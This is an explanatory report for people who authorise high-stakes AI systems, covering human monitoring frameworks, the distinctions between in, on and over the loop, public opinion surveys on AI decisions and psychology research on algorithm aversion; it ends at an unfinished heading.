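# Public reluctance to let AI make high-stakes decisions, and how human monitoring of such systems is justified

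## What high-stakes AI decisions and human monitoring are

High-stakes decisions are those with serious, hard-to-reverse consequences for the person they concern. Examples include diagnoses, parole rulings and refusals of benefits. AI systems now contribute to many of these decisions by scoring loan applicants, ranking job candidates and flagging scans for radiologists. Many people who use AI daily still object to letting it make such decisions alone. Governments and companies usually respond with human monitoring, which covers all human checking of an AI system, including reviewing single cases, tracking performance over time and auditing records. Most of the literature calls this "human oversight".

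The questions in this field depend on who is asking. This report is written for people who must authorise a high-stakes AI system before it is used on real cases, such as a hospital's medical director or the head of a benefits agency, and for people who must judge afterwards whether it was properly authorised, such as an auditor or an ombudsman. They don't have to build the system, but they need to know what kind of arrangement they are looking at, and the usual terms help them less than they should.

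### Which decisions count as high-stakes

Severity of harm is an obvious test of whether a decision is high-stakes, but it is not enough alone. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, advises organisations in its 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* to weigh both the severity and the probability of a possible harm before deciding how closely people should be involved. A hospital assessing the risk of a wrong diagnosis will reach a different answer from a clothing shop assessing the risk of a wrong recommendation. The regulator also lists other factors, including whether anyone can reverse the harm, whether the person harmed can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible.

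Feasibility is an odd item in that list because it doesn't affect how much is at stake in a decision. Grab, a ride-hailing company and one of the regulator's worked cases, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. It left people out of individual allocations because nobody could keep up and because a poor allocation does little or no harm to life. A benefits agency may also have more claims than its staff can read, but a wrong refusal is just as serious for the claimant.

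### Three roles for the AI

An AI system can advise a person who makes the decision, as when a judge deciding on parole weighs a risk score alongside the file and the hearing, then makes her own ruling. It can also produce a finished decision, such as a refusal letter, that goes out only once an official approves it. Or it can decide alone, so that the refusal takes effect unless somebody steps in.

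Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish between requiring a person's approval, which they call a gate, and allowing a person to veto, which they call a switch. They point to a scale of automation levels, published by researchers in 2000, on which the two are one level apart. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a limited time. If the official responsible is away from her desk, nothing happens at level 5, but the decision goes through at level 6.

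The boundary between advice and sign-off is easier to cross without noticing. A person must act in both cases, but the judge has to form a view, while the official with a finished letter only has to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender whose system proposes which accounts to restructure, freeze or send to collection. A reviewer handles about three hundred proposals a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each over an eight-hour shift. The reviewer formally makes the decisions, but if they lack the time, information or authority to change outcomes, the arrangement is nominal review.

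European law has started to look beyond a system's formal role in a decision. In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. As Darapaneni and colleagues read the ruling, the score was the decision because the lender simply adopted it. To learn what role a system really has, an authoriser should therefore ask how often people depart from its output, and on what grounds.

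### What human monitoring consists of

The rest of this report uses the definition of human monitoring in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields developed out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Under this definition, an organisation designates and trains people to observe the system against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. A bystander who happens to spot an error does not count. The monitors must also be able to intervene by correcting an output, halting the process, passing the case upwards or having the system retrained. Monitoring is effective if harms become rarer and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the EU's own privacy watchdog, similarly says that effective oversight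 has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

This test is demanding, and it is hard to apply before the system runs, when the person authorising it has no outcomes to examine. Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". The authoriser can, however, check preconditions in advance, and Gaube and colleagues name five. The three for watching are that the relevant information reaches the monitors, that they can pick it out, and that they interpret it correctly. The two for acting are that the monitors have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and that the intervention is workable in the time and with the resources available. A reviewer who sees only a score, without the file behind it, lacks the relevant information. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the AI's output make monitors less willing to intervene. If any precondition is missing,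 there is good reason to expect that harm will not fall, though meeting all five does not prove that it will.

Gaube and colleagues also describe three levels of success for human monitoring. At the lowest level, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is harder, because people must recognise wrong outputs and override them, replacing the AI's decision with a different one. At the third and hardest level, person and machine together outperform either alone, which requires the reviewer to correct the bad outputs without changing the good ones. This last result can't be assumed, since *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey of over a hundred studies in which the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone.

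### Three layers, and a scan of the head

Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into a real-time, a systemic and a compliance layer, and apply this division to an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool marks suspicious regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and moves suspected cases up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist keeps authority over the report. A missed bleed can delay a referral to neurosurgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

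Real-time monitoring is case review, in which a person checks one AI decision while the case is open and can change it. The reporting radiologist compares the tool's output with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, and overrides the tool where its output conflicts with them. She should know that the tool tends to go wrong on images with motion, changes left by an operation, or calcifications.

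At the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers review alert rates, clusters of overrides, turnaround times and incident reports across many cases. They do this weekly or monthly, and after any incident or update. They look for errors concentrated in one group of patients and for drift, which is a change in the system's performance over time because the cases, the setting or the system itself has changed. They can have the tool recalibrated, restrict its use or suspend it.

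At the compliance layer, compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies check the system against its approved use, the law and the contract. They can order retraining or withdraw certification. Gaube and colleagues define this layer as monitoring "in real-time", but in their own, more believable example, compliance staff work from periodic audits and notices of serious incidents.

Suppose the hospital changes its scanning protocol and the tool begins to miss small bleeds. A radiologist catches one and overrides the output. This protects the patient, but she can't tell from a single miss that the tool has a new problem. A senior colleague who reviews the month's overrides together may notice that they began with the new protocol, and can suspend the tool. Compliance staff then check whether the hospital was using it outside its approved conditions. Each layer relies on information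 from the one before it, so the later checks depend on someone recording the overrides.

The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. The radiologist in the example both uses the tool and monitors it. Baum and Laux consider this a weakness, since someone whose work depends on a process loses some of the independence needed to judge it. Where a second reader is too expensive, they recommend an independent person at the systemic or compliance layer. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found that splitting the duty between two designated monitors risked each leaving it to the other.

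### In, on and over the loop

Practitioners more often speak of a human "in the loop". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase has several origins: in aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's responses train the model. Usage therefore varies. PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish them, as does *Principles into Practice*, a text on military uses, in which the person over the loop has strategic oversight without fine control. The European Commission also uses "human-in-command", which the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), explains as people setting the rules and limits within which the AI operates.

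An authoriser will find it most useful to distinguish three meanings, which correspond roughly to the AI's roles and the monitoring layers as follows.

| Label | What the person does | Role of the AI | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must act before any decision takes effect | Advises, or decides subject to sign-off | Real-time |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop or change a decision that would otherwise take effect | Decides alone | Real-time |
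| Over the loop | Sets limits beforehand and reviews results in the aggregate | Any of the three | Systemic; compliance where outside rules apply |

The fit is imperfect because Baum and Laux count periodic review as a delayed form of being on the loop and the setting of limits as an anticipatory form, so their use of "on the loop" extends well into the systemic layer. Whatever the timings are called, they are worth distinguishing for the reason Baum and Laux give, which is that only a person who can act before a decision takes effect can change it for the applicant concerned. The Spanish portal illustrates "on the loop" with a bank whose system blocks suspicious transactions and whose analyst can reverse the block. That works for payments, which the bank can release the next morning, but a later reversal can't give back a month someone has spent in prison.

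Baum and Laux go further by arguing that true oversight always means being on the loop. Someone who must click "approve" on every output is a component of the process, and if she clicks by routine she oversees nothing. In their view, this matters legally. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a token human presence might be enough to satisfy it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act demands effective oversight of high-risk systems, which a well-prepared person with a veto may provide better than an inattentive person who approves every output. Their conclusion is sound, but their terminology is stricter than it needs to be. An official who reads the file before she signs does reduce harm, which is what counts under Gaube and colleagues' definition. *Humanwashing* argues that the loop metaphor should be dropped altogether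 because it hides how people and machines actually combine. The metaphor will probably survive, but an authoriser can at least treat it as describing a person's position in the process, without assuming that the person can affect the outcome.

### What earlier automation taught

Nearly all the practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) say that keeping people "in the loop" is the current default, and many expect to move them "on the loop" as confidence grows. Older research on aircraft and industrial plants suggests caution, because this move tends to make the human's task harder.

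In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone must notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without use and a breakdown calls for more skill than normal operation.

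Bainbridge's most troubling point is that the operator who monitors an automatic controller has "an impossible task". The plant uses the controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it is doing the job well. When the two disagree, it is unclear which should prevail.

Not all of this applies to parole boards and radiology departments. Reading a file is more engaging than watching a motionless dial, although reviewing hundreds of similar proposals in a day may be nearly as monotonous. The problem of competence applies more directly, since agencies often adopt AI because they expect it to judge more accurately than their staff. But it is easier to address there than in Bainbridge's plant, because the radiologist may have information about the patient that the tool lacks, and the systemic layer can use later outcomes to compare the two. *The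 ironies of human factors* (2025) also criticizes specialists for tending to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, when few of their own remedies would work without it.

Bainbridge expected people to remain part of automated systems, partly because "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". This reason would hold even if the human component did no good.

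### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system merits that reliance. A survey can measure trust, but trustworthiness depends on how the system performs and on the people and procedures around it. People may therefore rely on a system that does not merit it, or refuse to rely on one that does.

| | People rely on the system | People refuse the system |
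|---|---|---|
| **The system merits reliance** | Sound reliance | Mistaken refusal: people go without better decisions |
| **The system does not merit reliance** | Mistaken reliance: its errors reach the people it judges | Sound refusal |

Each mistake has a well-known psychological source. Mistaken reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Mistaken refusal comes from algorithm aversion, a preference for the human decision even when the algorithm performs as well or better. The same defect can contribute to both. In the head CT example, Gaube and colleagues note that badly calibrated confidence scores may produce either overtrust or underuse.

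Human monitoring can affect how trustworthy an AI system is and, separately, how much people trust it. A reviewer who catches errors makes the system more trustworthy, even if patients don't know the reviewer exists. A notice that a doctor checks every scan may raise trust even if the checks catch nothing. Gaube and colleagues warn of this illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Public reluctance is therefore not necessarily a mistake for the authoriser to correct. For example, a prisoner who objects to an AI parole ruling because no reviewer has time to open the file may have judged the system accurately.

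## Measuring what the public will accept

An authoriser has to know what people are refusing before deciding whether they are right to refuse an AI system, and guessing is unreliable. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than healthcare providers assumed, with human oversight as the main selling point. Authorisers can survey people instead of guessing, but the results depend heavily on what the questions mention and leave out.

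The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by researchers at Rutgers University, surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who is hired, lent money, admitted to college, paroled or moved up the queue for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI to have no role. About a third (34%) would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26% would allow the same for parole.

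Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the report, concludes that people are "somewhat comfortable with a role for AI" if it doesn't make the final decision. This overstates support in hiring and parole, where more people rejected AI altogether than accepted its help. Even counting those who would let AI decide alone, fewer than 44% accepted any role for it in hiring, and fewer than 36% in parole. Leaving the final decision to a person therefore does not satisfy everyone who objects to AI deciding alone.

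### Naming the decision and the AI's role

A useful survey question names one decision and one role for the AI, so that the answer applies to a system somebody might install. From 22 to 28 June 2026, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults about eight healthcare tasks (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls*). For each task, respondents could accept AI working alone, accept it with a final human review, or want no AI. For translating for a patient, 26% accepted AI alone, 52% wanted human review and 12% wanted no AI. For deciding insurance claims, 5% accepted AI alone and 46% wanted no AI. A single figure for "acceptance of AI in healthcare" would hide this difference between tasks.

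Combining the roles into one figure can also mislead. Pew correctly reports that 78% are open to AI translation, but a hospital that cited this to justify unreviewed translation would have the support of only 26% of the public. The term "human review" is also vague. Most respondents probably imagine someone who reads the case, so their answers don't support nominal review, in which an official approves three hundred proposals a day. An authoriser who commissions a survey should describe the review as it will actually happen, including how much time the reviewer will have.

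The question should also make clear whom the decision concerns. Commenting on a Quinnipiac University poll (2025), the business professor Tamilla Triantoro observed that Americans resisted AI in decisions about jobs, loans and healthcare but were more open to it in policing, possibly because they saw policing as protecting society. The parole figures fit this explanation poorly, since fewer people accepted AI help with parole than with hiring, even though parole decisions also protect society and concern someone other than most respondents.

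One of the closest measurements for benefits decisions is a 2024 survey cited in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the survey, 40% thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were uncertain. This is more favourable than the American results, but "help process and approve" could mean anything from sorting the post to granting the claim, so an agency planning to let AI refuse claims can't rely on it.

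The agency also cannot assume that its claimants think like the general public. In the Pew survey, 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults. The local news report *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) adds that 43% of higher-income adults were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. A national average probably overstates acceptance among people who depend on benefits, so the agency should survey its claimants.

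### What general questions hide

Many of the polls that make headlines don't mention a specific decision. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten also considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A medical director learns little from either figure, because someone can want AI companies to slow down and still want a tool that finds bleeding in head scans, and respondents may take "human control" to mean a doctor checking an image or a government restraining a dangerous machine.

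Answers to general and specific questions can even move differently over time. Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% answered "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI did worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but hardly moved for hiring recommendations. A hospital or an employer that looked only at the general trend would miss how opinion had changed, or not changed, about its own use of AI.

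A stable average can also hide large shifts. In the Rutgers survey, 46% had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, the same share as in late 2024, but confidence had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Experience with AI systems is very unlikely to have moved the two parties in opposite directions by such similar amounts, so the answers probably also reflect feelings about politics or the companies involved. Wider experience with AI has not changed the overall mood either. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, and the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, even though use spread quickly.

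Asking people whether they trust AI to make "ethical" or "unbiased" decisions is only slightly better. YouGov (2026) put both questions to 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April. It found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make "ethical" decisions, and 32% trusted it that much to make "unbiased" ones. Changing one word moved the result by nine points, and neither result shows whether a bank's applicants would accept an automated loan refusal.

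Outside the United States, the OECD's 2025 trust survey asked people how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI in future would achieve six outcomes. On average across member countries, 43% were confident of better-tailored services and 42% of lower costs. Fewer were confident of fair treatment (35%), transparency (34%) or protection of personal information (32%). People were almost evenly split on whether humans would keep oversight and the final decision in critical areas, with 37% confident and 36% not. This last item measures what people expect rather than what they want. Someone who insists on a human decision-maker but doubts that the government will provide one counts as "not confident", and an agency can't win that person over just by announcing a reviewer.

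The OECD also sorts respondents by the number of outcomes they are confident about, and labels the 35% who are confident about none "very skeptical". Only scores of 6 or higher count as confident, so this group includes anyone who answered 5, the neutral midpoint, to all six questions. Some of the reported scepticism may therefore be indifference or a lack of information, and the same caution applies to differences between countries. More than 40% of people had low confidence in countries including Estonia, Ireland, Norway and the United Kingdom, while Korea and Switzerland were notably more positive. Countries with high trust in their institutions were not consistently more optimistic about government AI, so an agency with a good reputation can't assume that people will accept its system.

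### Saying how well people do the same job

Gallup found in both 2023 and 2026 that Americans believed AI performed worse than people at every task it asked about. When a survey question doesn't specify how well the AI performs, respondents probably assume it performs worse. Those who reject the AI may want a person to decide, or they may simply think a person would make fewer mistakes. These reasons call for different responses, because better evidence about performance could change the second without affecting the first.

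One way to separate them is to tell respondents how well the AI and the human alternative perform. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults whose information they would rely on if an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% chose the AI alone, while 14% chose a human alone and 81% a combination.

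Only the 14% who chose the human alone clearly preferred a person to a more accurate machine, so the fact that 97% did not choose AI alone doesn't prove algorithm aversion. The 81% who chose the combination may have assumed that two readers catch more tumours than one, which is a reasonable guess if nobody tells them otherwise. The question gives the relative accuracy of the AI and the human but not of the combination, and the review of over a hundred studies mentioned earlier found that combinations often do worse than the better party alone. We can't tell how many of the 81% would still want the radiologist involved if her involvement led to more missed tumours.

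A hospital could estimate how much of the reluctance depends on beliefs about accuracy by showing a random half of respondents an error rate for each of the three arrangements and comparing their answers with those of the other half. The estimate will be imperfect because some people will not believe the figures. The figures should come from tests of the system in question. If the hospital does not yet know how often its reviewers catch errors, it should not promise respondents that adding human review is safer.

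### Leaving room for "don't know"

Many people have never thought about AI in parole or insurance, and a question that lets them only accept or refuse it pushes them to produce an opinion. The Quinnipiac poll suggests how many such people there may be. Asked whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, 46% of respondents chose "don't you know enough about it to say", which interviewers offered as an answer. Only 11% gave no opinion on whether AI would do more good or harm in daily life, a question that didn't offer that answer. The subjects differ, so the wording can't explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to be a concern for any survey that reports only two answers.

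The "unsure" option can also distort comparisons over time. IT-Online reported on an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 US adults, in which 60% would be uncomfortable if their own healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments, and 39% would be comfortable, leaving almost nobody undecided. In June 2026, 60% were again uncomfortable, but 30% were comfortable and 10% were unsure. Comfort may have fallen by nine points, or hesitant people who would once have answered "comfortable" may have chosen "unsure" instead.

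There is some evidence for a real decline. HealthDay (2026) describes a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre in which the share of Americans open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%. A real decline and the change in question wording could both have contributed, and separating their effects would require asking the old and new versions side by side. Discomfort stayed at 60% under both formats, so it is the safer of the two figures to quote.

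An authoriser should keep undecided respondents visible in the results. Pew Research Center (2026) separates people who choose "not sure" from those who skip the question, which is sensible because only the first group gave an answer. Dropping both groups and recalculating the percentages would make the public look more settled than it is. On Pew's comfort question, the share who are uncomfortable would rise from 60% to 67%.

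People who do have a view may not understand the technology. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48% correct. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Including a short, factual description of the system in the survey question is therefore worthwhile, even for experienced users.

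### Choosing who answers

Some of the main American surveys use probability samples and others use nonprobability samples. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, which lets the pollster calculate a margin of sampling error. In a nonprobability sample, people volunteer for a panel and the pollster fills quotas for age, sex and similar traits. Weighting can correct for the traits measured, but not reliably for others, such as a general willingness to try new technology.

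| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Selection | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Random telephone numbers | ±3.3 points |
| Yam and colleagues | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Panel recruited by random address | ±1.8 points |
| Rutgers | 5 July–1 August | 5,154 | Online panel with quotas | Not applicable: nonprobability sample |
| Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Random-sample panel | ±2.9 points |

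The Rutgers survey is the largest, but its size does not correct for how it recruited respondents. People who answer online surveys may well use AI more than others do. Quinnipiac's telephone poll provides a rough but reassuring check, since 27% of its respondents said they had never used AI tools, which leaves about the same share of users as the 72% in the Rutgers survey. The Pew results for insurance claims also show a high level of refusal. An authoriser can rely on the broad pattern, but should put less weight on small differences between decisions in the Rutgers data.

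An organisation surveying its own patients or claimants has an advantage over national pollsters because it already has a list of them from which to draw names at random. For a simple random sample, the margin of error is at most about 1 divided by the square root of the number of people who answer, so 400 answers give a margin of roughly 5 percentage points either way, and 100 give 10. This assumes that people who reply resemble those who don't. If only 60 of 400 people answer, the organisation should follow up with the other 340 before writing to another 400, because a larger sample would not reduce the bias from non-response.

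### Using AI and being judged by it

In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. People can use a chatbot without trusting it because they can check or ignore its answers, so this is less of a contradiction than Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, suggested when he called it a striking one. A loan applicant whom AI turns down can't check or ignore the decision.

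Comparing two percentages also requires care, because they may describe different people. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. This group may not overlap at all with the 60% who are uncomfortable with their provider using AI for diagnosis, since the two figures add up to less than 100%. In the Rutgers figures, 72% have used AI and more than 90% would not let it make the final decision on a loan, so at least 62% of adults must belong to both groups. Familiarity also doesn't seem to remove the worry, since 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

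Even people who use AI are more willing to delegate some tasks than others. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios in which an AI agent could carry out a task, five in each of nine areas of life, and gave every respondent one random scenario from each area. Because the same people judged all nine areas, a difference between travel and health can't merely reflect more cautious people answering about health. Respondents were most willing to delegate communication and travel, and less willing to delegate mental health, physical health and professional tasks. In their written answers, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person kept some involvement or the final say.

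Respondents who had already used AI for a task were also more willing to automate it. Experience may reduce reluctance, but people who were willing from the start are also more likely to have tried AI, and a single survey can't show which came first. The study offers less evidence about high-stakes decisions than its range suggests. Its 289 respondents were spread over five scenarios in each area, so only about 58 judged any one scenario, and all of them were choosing an assistant for themselves, not being asked to accept a ruling from an agency's AI.

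All of these studies record what people say they would do. To learn whether people refuse in practice, an organisation would have to offer a real choice, for example between an automated loan decision today and a loan officer's decision in two weeks, and count how many applicants wait. It should also vary the delay, because an applicant who would lose a house by waiting may accept the automated decision without approving of it. Some decisions don't allow this test, because a benefits claimant can't take her claim to another agency and a prisoner can't choose another parole board. Where people have no alternative, their continued use of a service is no evidence that they accept how it makes decisions, and a low number of complaints is weak evidence at best.

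## Finding out why people hesitate

Surveys show how many people would refuse an AI decision, but they seldom separate doubts about the AI's accuracy from other objections. Psychologists have tried to separate them with experiments that change one thing at a time, such as whether people have seen the machine make mistakes or whether they can adjust its output. Most participants were choosing a forecaster or a doctor for themselves, so the results apply only partly to people who have a decision imposed on them.

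### Less forgiveness for machines

People seem to forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. The experiment first split participants at random into four equal groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students next to the true results, one made their own predictions and saw how those turned out, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

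Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform them, although in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could have been due to chance.

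The effect persisted even when the performance gap was much larger. In a task about airline traffic, seeing the model err still put participants off using it, although their own predictions had nearly twice as much error. The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so vanity was not the only cause.

Most participants were willing to use the model before they saw any errors. Opposition to a new system may therefore be weak at launch and grow after its first publicised mistake. If so, a survey taken before launch will overstate later acceptance. Participants who had seen no results also expected the model to be far more accurate than it was. They thought it would rank 30 of the 50 US states exactly right by number of airline passengers, but it ranked only 6 correctly. An agency that advertises its system as highly accurate may cause the same disappointment.

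Part of the explanation may be that participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes. If a person learns from an error and a machine repeats it, the machine's error is a stronger reason to expect more errors. The first experiment gives little evidence that people did learn, since their average error was about 27 percentiles in both the practice round and the paid round. But the belief matters to an authoriser because monitoring can help an AI system improve after mistakes. Staff can find the system's errors and have it corrected, and the organisation can show people that this happens.

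### Doubts about being treated as an individual

A patient can accept that a system is right on average and still doubt that it will be right about her. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) attribute much of the resistance to medical AI to this worry, which they call uniqueness neglect. Their paper, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, defends the ten experiments behind this claim, which were published a year earlier. Participants were less willing to use an automated provider than a human one, and would pay less for it. A better record also persuaded them less when the provider was automated.

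The experimenters then removed the suspected cause. Resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as tailored to the patient, when the patient was somebody else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. In a summary from NYU Stern, his business school, Bonezzi recommends having physicians "verify and endorse" what the AI proposes, though only the verifying would make the system more trustworthy.

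These findings apply when the human and the AI perform equally well. Pezzo and Beckstead reanalysed the data and found that people clearly preferred the AI once they knew it outperformed the human. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. In their account, resistance is one consideration among several, and a good enough record or a low enough price can outweigh it. This suggests that people will probably still prefer doctors to an AI that is only as good.

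The worry that a system will overlook something is sometimes correct. A system can use only the information it receives, so a benefits system with no field for illness can't take into account that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital. An authoriser can ask people what they think the system would overlook, then check whether it receives that information. If it doesn't, people are objecting to a defect, which better publicity won't fix. The results for "somebody else" suggest that a survey asking about AI care for patients in general will understate how reluctant people are to accept it for themselves.

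### Objections to machines making moral choices

Some people object to a machine making the decision at all, however well it decides. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports this aversion in six studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. The aversion was associated with participants' perception that machines can neither fully think nor feel. In two studies, people objected even when the machine's decision turned out well. This objection differs from a worry about errors because a perfect record would not resolve it.

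The link to thinking and feeling comes from a mediation analysis, which checks statistically whether one measured attitude accounts for another. It can't prove which attitude came first, and people who already dislike a machine's decision may be more willing to deny that it has a mind. An experiment that changes how people see the machine gives better evidence. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judged machines more like humans when they saw the machines as having more agency, meaning the ability to plan and act, but not when they saw them as having more capacity to feel. If that is right, giving a system a sympathetic manner would do little to meet the objection. However, the experiment tested how people judge what machines do, and people might apply a different standard to what machines should be allowed to decide.

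In parole decisions, the objection applies to the moral judgement of whether a prisoner's risk of reoffending justifies another year in prison, but not to the forecast of that risk. A parole board that wants to respect the objection can let the AI make the forecast and make the moral judgement itself. This fails if the board treats the score as the ruling, as the lender did in the SCHUFA case.

### Loss of control

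People are more willing to use an imperfect system if they can change what it produces. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted school students' scores on a mathematics test and could choose to use a statistical model. They knew in advance that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its predictions unchanged, 32% chose it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions, 73% did. People who could change the model's predictions also made more accurate final predictions, because fewer of them rejected the model, and those who rejected it did worse by themselves.

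A second experiment, with 816 people online, reduced how much participants could adjust the model's predictions. Of those who couldn't change them, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust them by 2. In a related study, people also preferred to use another person's predictions when they could modify them, so the desire for control isn't limited to machines. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a law review article that applies this research to areas such as bail decisions, also treats agency and control as a separate cause of aversion.

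For human monitoring, the second experiment is more worrying than encouraging. Letting people adjust the model's output by 2 percentiles raised acceptance by 21 points, though so small a change can hardly correct a model that is wrong by 17.5 percentiles. An organisation could win over its own staff with a power to override that changes almost nothing, and nobody could tell this from the rise in acceptance.

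The control also belonged to the person using the model. A bank that lets its loan officers override an AI system gives control to the officers, not to the applicant. She had no control when a person decided either, so her objection may be that she can't argue with the decision-maker. A right to correct her data or contest the result would address that objection more directly than a reviewer she never meets.

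### Distrust of the institution

None of these experiments measures distrust of the organisation behind the AI, and some rule it out by design. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had built the model, and participants had no reason to think the analysts wanted them to lose. A benefits claimant may have such a reason, because the agency chooses how much evidence of ineligibility the system needs before it refuses a claim. If the agency is under pressure to cut spending, claimants may suspect it of requiring too little evidence. They would still have grounds to object even if the system applied the agency's standard with perfect accuracy.

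The opposite shifts in confidence among Democrats and Republicans fit this explanation but don't prove it. An agency can test for distrust of itself the same way it can test beliefs about accuracy, by splitting a survey sample at random. Half the respondents read that the agency runs the system, and the other half read that an independent body does. With 400 answers in each half, a gap of more than about 7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. To test the other reasons, one version of the description can mention that claimants may correct their data, and another that the AI only prepares the file for an official. Asking people directly for their reasons is cheaper and worth doing first, but some will probably mention accuracy because it is the easiest objection to put into words.

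Efforts to find out why people hesitate have gone wrong if the organisation answers every objection with accuracy figures. Those figures may persuade someone who doubts the system's competence, but they are irrelevant to a claimant who thinks the agency wants to refuse her.

### How strong the aversion is on average

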